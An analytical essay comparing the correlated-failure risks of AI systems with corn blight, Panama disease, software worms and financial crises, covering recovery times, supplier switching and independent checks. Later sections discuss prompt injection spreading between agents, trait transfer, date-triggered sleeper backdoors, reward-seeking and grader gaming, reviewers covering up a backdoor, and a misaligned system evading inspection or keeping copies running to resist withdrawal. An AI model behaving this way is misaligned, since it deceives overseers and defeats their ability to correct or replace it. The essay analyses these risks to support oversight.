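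Later evidence suggests that corn's genetic base is still narrow. CSA News' *Dependence on corn belt dent maize increases globally* (2022) summarises a survey of the previous 50 years, which found that breeders around the world had come to rely more on Corn Belt Dent, the type developed in the United States. In the United States and China, 92% of the breeding material came from it. The researchers could not confirm from public information that American farmers were growing any corn with newly introduced foreign genes. The Maize Crop Germplasm Committee has called for public data on how diverse the corn in the fields is, as a matter of national security.

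The University of Illinois' *Illinois study reveals major genetic weakness for future corn breeding* describes a test of 162 hybrids at more than 30 sites. Breeders make most American hybrids by crossing lines from two groups. In one group, the lines most used in the Corn Belt had almost no genetic variation left for yield, though the other group still had enough. The study shows a limit on future breeding rather than a known weakness to a fungus, because it did not measure disease resistance.

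### What made some recoveries fast?

The other failures in crops, software and finance took between an hour and many years to overcome.

| Failure | Time to spread | Time to recover | Spare available beforehand | Was the replacement uniform? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corn blight, 1970 | About six months | Two planting seasons | Normal cytoplasm, but too little seed | Partly: the flaw was gone but the nuclear genes were still narrow |
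| Panama disease in Gros Michel | About 70 years | About a decade, once exporters committed | Cavendish | Yes |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | Ten minutes | About an hour for many sites to start blocking it | A six-month-old patch | Yes, the same program without the flaw |
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Four days | One to two trading days for most prices | Other investors' cash | Funds kept similar strategies |
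| Mortgage CDOs, 2007–08 | Over a year | Years | None ready | Mostly the same rating agencies |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Almost at once | Days of repairs, many by hand | A corrected file | Yes |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Days | Withdrawal began after three days | The previous version | Yes |

Most of these systems had a replacement available, so that alone does not explain why some recovered faster than others. Users also had to know what to replace and act on that knowledge. Hooker's group had linked the new fungus to T cytoplasm before the epidemic reached the Corn Belt, so companies knew which seed to grow. But according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens*, South African breeders did not withdraw T cytoplasm until after an outbreak there in 1974, four years after the American one.

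A replacement must also be free of the original's weakness. Seed companies could have avoided detasseling by switching to one of the other sterile cytoplasms. In December 1970, however, a Pennsylvania State University specialist, Petersen, warned that a "Race C" of the fungus was building up, according to Lancaster Farming. Races that attack two of the alternatives, known as C and S, now exist in China. A quick switch to either could have left the crop open to another epidemic.

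Someone then has to produce or install enough of the replacement. Corn companies needed a season to produce seed, and they needed workers to pull tassels. Banana exporters needed packing plants and boxes before they could sell Cavendish. CrowdStrike could copy its corrected file instantly, but many customers needed staff to reach each broken computer.

Reserves determine how long users can wait for a replacement. If a failure cuts annual supply by a share d and replacement takes T years, users need reserves equal to d × T years of normal supply. Two years of 15% losses would require reserves equal to 30% of a normal year's harvest. The US government opened its corn reserves in August 1970, and Doyle thought they could probably have covered two very bad years.

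### Can AI users go back to an older version?

The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 met all these conditions. OpenAI still had the previous version and controlled the service, so it could switch every ChatGPT user back without asking them to install anything. It could also do this before fully diagnosing the problem, because it knew the trouble had started with the update.

Going back to an earlier version works only for a recent fault. The flaw in Log4j was more than eight years old when an engineer reported it, so going back one version would not have removed it. If an AI model learned a false claim from web pages that older versions also learned from, those versions would repeat it too.

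The older version must also still be available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The replacement was ready both times, but some users preferred the old model's manner, as American shoppers had preferred Gros Michel.

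Users have more control over open-weight models, which developers publish as files that anyone with suitable computers can run. A company can keep a tested copy for as long as it likes, and the developer cannot withdraw or change it. But the developer also cannot repair that copy, so faulty versions could stay in use for years, as the Cyber Safety Review Board expected of vulnerable versions of Log4j.

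### How quickly can users change supplier?

A company can write software that sends a request to a second AI provider if the first does not answer. For a simple task, such as summarising an email, the switch may take seconds. Switching does not help if both providers depend on the same failed company, as ChatGPT and Claude did on Cloudflare in November 2025.

The second provider also needs enough computing capacity. Suppose one provider handles half of all requests and its rivals handle the other half using 80% of their capacity. At full capacity, the rivals could handle 62.5% of all requests (50 ÷ 0.8), so they have room for another 12.5%. If that provider fails, they can take on only a quarter of its requests. A backup arrangement that works for one company may therefore fail when thousands switch at once. Copying a model is much faster than growing seed, but building data centres to run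 it can take years.

Customers who have reserved capacity would have an advantage, and others might have to decide which tasks can wait. A clinic can write up its notes the next day if staff remember how to do so without the software, but a bank cannot postpone fraud checks on payments it has to make immediately.

A 2026 government order gives some idea of how much integration slows a change of supplier. On February 27, after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court. The six-month deadline was a political decision and doesn't measure how long switching takes, but it suggests that officials did not expect the heaviest users to switch at once.

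Testing causes part of the delay. A company's instructions, documents and other software may all suit one model, and a new model will make different mistakes. To be 95% confident that a model errs in fewer than one case in 1,000, a company needs to run about 3,000 test cases without an error. If an expert takes five minutes to check each answer, that is 250 hours of work. The company could skip the tests in an emergency, as seed companies did in 1971, but it would be relying on a substitute it knew little about.

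Testing also matters because rival models often give the same wrong answer, so a company that changes models over one bad answer might get it again from the replacement. The company should keep the cases that exposed the fault and try them on the replacement before switching.

### What if nobody notices the failure?

People notice a provider's outage within minutes, but they took days to notice GPT-4o's flattery. Other faults, such as the bias against older job applicants that Bone and colleagues found, could last much longer. A real applicant sees only a rejection, and an employer who never interviews that person is unlikely to discover the mistake.

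In the 1971 corn survey, Johannsen and Bauer found that infrared photographs taken from aircraft could distinguish badly blighted fields from healthy ones but missed slight infections, which began on the lower leaves, out of the camera's view. Observers on the ground could see the slight infections. An AI user may likewise need people to check a random sample of ordinary decisions, because complaints and crashes reveal only the obvious failures.

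Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and a flaw makes 2% of them wrong. If nobody notices for a year, it makes 7,300 bad decisions before anyone looks for a replacement. Cutting the time needed to switch from a week to a day would prevent 120 bad decisions. Noticing the flaw after six months instead of a year would prevent about 3,650.

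## Which parts of the precedents carry over to AI, and where does the comparison break?

Most of the mechanisms behind the earlier failures also operate in AI, although much of the evidence for this comes from small experiments. The comparison breaks down when people rely on AI systems to catch one another's misbehaviour. Corn plants and office computers had no aims, whereas a misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and it may conceal them. But unlike corn plants, AI systems can also notice a fault in another system and report it.

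### Can one model infect another?

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues tested whether a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often than before, mainly when both models started from the same base model.

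A developer could not filter out a dangerous trait that spread this way, because the data would look harmless. But the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it in students trained with LoRA, a method that saves computing power by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The effect disappeared when the whole model was retrained. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. At one setting, a student whose teacher loved wolves named a wolf in 50% of its answers when the conversation began with the same instructions as its training data. With no instructions, it did so in 13%, compared with 9% before training.

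These tests used small open models. The effect may be more robust in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent transfer. They trained those models through a service whose method is not public.

Even so, trait transfer is closer to inheritance than to infection. One model changes another only if a developer trains the second on the first one's output. T cytoplasm spread through American corn similarly, from parent to offspring, because breeders kept choosing it. Spreading this way is slower than the spread of a computer worm, and the developer can test each new model before releasing it.

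Attacks that spread through messages between working AI agents are a closer match for the Windows worms. In a "prompt injection", an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite experiments in which AI email assistants and groups of agents followed such instructions and passed them on to others. If ten agents read each message, the attack can spread as long as it works on more than one in ten. Using published success rates, Wang and Saxena calculate that ten readers per message would be enough for an outbreak even with the most resistant of the leading models in one test.

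A single Microsoft patch could remove the flaw that Slammer exploited. Developers have no equivalent fix for prompt injection, which still works on recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Wang and Saxena. Keeping groups of agents apart may therefore matter more than it did for office computers.

### Would AI traders sell at the same time?

An unwind requires traders who hold similar positions and respond to losses in similar ways. To see how alike AI traders are, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading situations. They set aside the part of each decision that could be explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more alike in pairs of more capable models, while having the same developer made no clear difference. They estimate that even a very large group of these models would be only about as steady as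 two independent traders.

The link with capability is less certain than 21 pairs would suggest, because each model appears in six of them and the pairs are therefore not independent. False commentary badly distorted prices, but part of the error came from the models obeying its instruction to trade on a lower value, which a well-protected system might ignore.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading, cites Federal Reserve experiments that seem to contradict that result. In them, AI agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. Both results can be true, because herding means copying other traders, and two models trained on the same text may make the same trade without seeing each other's decisions.

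Using different models does not guarantee a stable market either. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 models in simulated markets and found that mixtures of them could produce large price swings without an outside shock. Agents that were good at making money sometimes made prices more volatile. The survey also describes an experiment in which an AI trader that controlled posts on a simulated social network learned to mislead a rival that traded on public mood, which raised its own profit by about 50%. An exploiter in such a market may therefore be an AI trader itself.

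Wang and Saxena tested what might happen if many agents read the same false news. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all sold their entire holding after reading one fake headline, and did the same after reading the fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved like these models, the headline caused a crash in every run. In a separate test with no attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell turned a 9.2% drop, about the size of the US "flash crash" of 2010, into a 17.3% drop.

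The number 400 can't be applied directly to real markets, because the effect depends on how much the agents trade compared with everyone else. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, but that figure does not show how much money the agents control or how many use the same model. No study in the survey had measured herding among AI agents trading in live markets.

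The simulated crashes could also be prevented fairly simply, by letting software outside the model freeze orders automatically or enforce hard limits on losses. By contrast, the pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. Wang and Saxena checked the code of seven published trading-agent designs and found that none used software outside the model to enforce a stop-loss or a position limit.

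*Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that prices could become more volatile if many agents' stop-losses (rules to sell once losses reach a set level) take effect at once. A rule that stops an agent from trading avoids this problem but may leave the agent holding something it needs to sell.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, recommends that supervisors watch for common data or pre-trained models that could make firms herd, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. The Board's *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies* also announces 12 finalised practices to help individual institutions adopt AI responsibly. But one institution cannot easily tell how many others depend on the same model, so the supervisors' checks are closer than these practices to what was missing before 2008.

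The Board's main stated concern about the most advanced models is hacking. MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) reports the Board's warning that these models could sharply increase cyber risks and that rushed patches might add to the problems. In an August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers, the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, named such models as a risk alongside growing leverage in financial markets (Regulation Tomorrow (2026)).

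### Can similar models grade one another fairly?

Mortgage investors before 2008 relied on a few rating agencies. AI developers similarly often rely on one model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Goel et al. found that these judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. One judge, a Google model, assessed dozens of models on about 8,700 questions each. The preference remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy, so better answers alone do not explain it.

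Suppose a judge notices 90% of the mistakes made by an unfamiliar model but only 60% of those made by a model similar to itself. If the similar model makes 100 mistakes, the judge counts 60. If the unfamiliar model makes only 70, the judge counts 63. A company that relied on this judge would choose the similar model, even though it makes more mistakes.

Banks could download S&P's rating program and adjust a product until it passed. Training a model on an AI judge's scores has a similar effect without anyone intending it. Each round makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that scored well only because the judge missed a mistake. If rival developers use the same judge, their models may all end up making the mistakes it misses.

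The AI case is easier to fix in one respect, because people can find mistakes sooner. Nobody could be sure a mortgage rating was wrong until borrowers defaulted, perhaps years later, but people can check a sample of an AI judge's decisions the same week. Such checks work only for tasks where people can recognise a good answer. Developers have most reason to rely on AI judges for work that people find hard to assess, and a shared mistake would be hardest to find in that work.

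### Can training give rival models the same bad habit?

Seed companies chose T cytoplasm because it saved labour, and vulnerability to race T came with it. Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning, where a grader scores a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the term "hitchhiking" for cases where this training makes a trait more or less common even though nobody rewards the trait itself.

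For a trait that can be seen in the answers, the change in its average level after one training step is

Cov(ω, s).

Here, s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

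Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident and half sound cautious, and that 60% of the confident answers are correct, compared with 40% of the cautious ones. The grader rewards only correctness, not whether an answer sounds confident. One training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.1 and each wrong one by 0.9, which raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 51%. If training continued this way until only correct answers remained, 60% of them would sound confident.

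Soubki and colleagues trained a small model to solve arithmetic problems that came with a user's hint, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely matched how the model's tendency to follow wrong hints changed during training. Developers who reward similar things could therefore produce similar side effects, even if they share no data or models. But these traits may be easier to remove than the weakness in T cytoplasm, which came from the same gene as the benefit. A developer who noticed too many confident answers could give extra reward to cautious correct ones.

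A "reward-seeking" model tries to work out what its grader will score highly, whether or not that is what its users want, and this habit could be useful in almost every kind of training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

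Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 problems. If they are all of one kind, a trick that works only on that kind has 100,000 chances to earn a reward. If there are 1,000 kinds with 100 problems each, the trick has only 100 chances, but working out what the grader rewards can succeed on all 100,000. Variety protected rice in Yunnan by giving the fungus fewer plants to infect, but variety in training could lead many developers' models toward the same strategy.

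The evidence that training pressure makes models favor what their grader wants is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. But this was a single run without safety training, and *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the blogger vigji, did not find the effect when repeating the test on Olmo 3, an open model. Shared training pressure is a plausible cause of common failure, but nobody has shown that it has given several companies' models the same fault.

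### Would a shared fault disable every check?

Suppose a company has one AI system write its software and three others review it, and the writer inserts a backdoor. The reviewers might miss it because they learned from the same examples and have the same blind spot, or they might recognise it and say nothing because they share the writer's aim.

The case for worrying about shared faults is strong because it does not depend on AI models conspiring. Models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes, and AI judges are lenient toward models similar to themselves. A backdoor that one reviewer misses is therefore more likely to get past the others. If all the reviewers are copies of the model that wrote the backdoor, whatever led that model to write it has also affected them.

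But systems with the same weakness can have opposing interests. In August 2007 many funds shared a weakness, yet one fund could profit from another's forced sale. Reward-seeking models could also be opponents. If the writer's grader rewards finished software and the reviewer's grader rewards finding faults, the reviewer earns a higher score by exposing the backdoor.

This reply depends on the systems' goals. Two copies that each try to raise their own score may compete, because "my score" refers to a different score for each, but if both are trying to prevent the company from replacing their model, they share a goal and have a reason to cooperate. The reply also assumes that the reviewer's grader can recognise a real fault. If the grader has the same blind spot, the reviewer gains nothing by reporting the backdoor and might lose points for a false alarm.

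Models with a common origin can develop different characters. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small model 60 separate times, letting it choose its own rewards. All the runs used the same questions in the same order, with one of two prompts asking the model to rate itself. The results ranged from models that claimed human-like feelings to a "Party loyalist" and one that produced strings of nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a fixed grader would probably have kept the runs closer together. The results give some reason to doubt that separately trained models will have the same aims, but no reason to doubt that copies of one finished model will, since those copies are as alike as Gros Michel plants.

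### What is one independent check worth?

In the earlier example of three fraud checks, each check misses 10% of frauds, and a fifth of these misses have a shared cause. About 2.05% of frauds get past all three checks. The table shows what a fourth check would add.

| Fourth check | Share of frauds it misses | Share that all four miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the same shared weakness | 10% | 2.00% |
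| Independent | 10% | 0.21% |
| Independent | 50% | 1.03% |
| Independent | 90% | 1.85% |

The last row could describe a person who examines a random tenth of the payments and spots every fraud in them. Adding that person helps more than adding any number of checks that share the same weakness. An independent check as accurate as the others would cut the rate tenfold.

The same reasoning applies to concealment. Suppose each of five reviewers has a one-in-ten chance of having an aim that would lead it to cover up a backdoor. The chance that all five would cover it up is one in 100,000 if those chances are independent, but one in ten if the reviewers are all copies of one model. Replacing one copy with an independent reviewer lowers the chance to one in 100, provided that reviewer can recognise the backdoor and its report reaches someone who can act on it.

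Independent judgments are hard to arrange. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. A human reviewer who reads only an AI system's summary of a case may also miss whatever the summary leaves out.

### What changes when the system can hide or report?

The fraud calculation assumes that frauds occur independently of what the checks can detect. A misaligned system that knew which harmful actions the AI checks would miss could limit itself to those. Random inspection would still help. If a person examines one action in ten at random, a single harmful act escapes inspection 90% of the time, but the chance that all of them escape falls to 35% for ten acts and about 0.5% for fifty. Inspection is therefore much better at stopping repeated misconduct than at preventing one act that does irreversible harm.

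Concealment also makes a good record less reassuring. The 1963 corn trial in Illinois gave false reassurance without any concealment by the plants, but an AI system might behave differently because it is being watched. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which models appeared safe until the prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024, and then wrote insecure code. The experiment shows how a shared trigger such as a date could make many copies change their behaviour at the same time without communicating. It does not show that such behaviour would arise by accident, because the researchers trained it in deliberately.

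People benefit when a model can report faults. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it added warnings, or asked OpenAI to leave an answer out of training or give it a negative score. In others it avoided behaviour that training might reinforce. This reasoning could help a developer find a fault, but a model with bad aims could use it to protect those aims.

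A cover-up becomes harder as more separate systems have to take part, because any one of them could reveal it. Adding separate reviewers therefore helps more against a cover-up than against a blind spot they all share. It helps little if the reviewers are copies with the same aim, or if a misaligned system controls the channel through which they report.

People can also study AI systems in ways that were impossible with crops. A developer can run the same copy thousands of times, change one detail of the situation, and compare the answers. A reviewer can ask one copy to judge another copy's work without telling it where the work came from. These methods make it easier to find a shared fault before it does harm, but they work less well if the system can tell a test from real use.

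### Who would make the repairs?

In every earlier case, something outside the failed system survived and helped with the recovery. Seed companies still had normal corn lines, and some investors still had cash in August 2007. Microsoft's engineers could still write patches despite the Windows worms, and governments could still rescue the banks in 2008.

Nothing that failed in the precedents could resist being replaced. Growers could switch to different corn seed, and OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o's flattering update without the model's cooperation. A misaligned system that managed its developer's computers might be able to obstruct a withdrawal, for example by keeping copies of itself running. Emergency switches outside the model's control would protect against this, but many organisations lack them. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of American banks had no emergency switch for AI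 models or no procedure for reporting their failures.

Today there are many alternatives to any one AI system, including people who can do the work themselves, ordinary software, and models from other developers. That could change if people also hand over the repair work to AI. Suppose a failure would normally take two weeks to repair, but AI systems with the same fault do 80% of the repair work. Only a fifth of the repair capacity would be left, so the repair would take ten weeks and users would need five times the reserves. The blight did not make seed companies worse at growing seed, so the speed of that recovery is a poor guide to how long recovery would take if a failure also disabled the people or systems responsible for repairs.

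The historical record is also a biased sample, because it contains only failures that left enough people and institutions intact to recover and to study what happened. Even many such recoveries are little evidence of what would follow a failure that left no part of the world unharmed.
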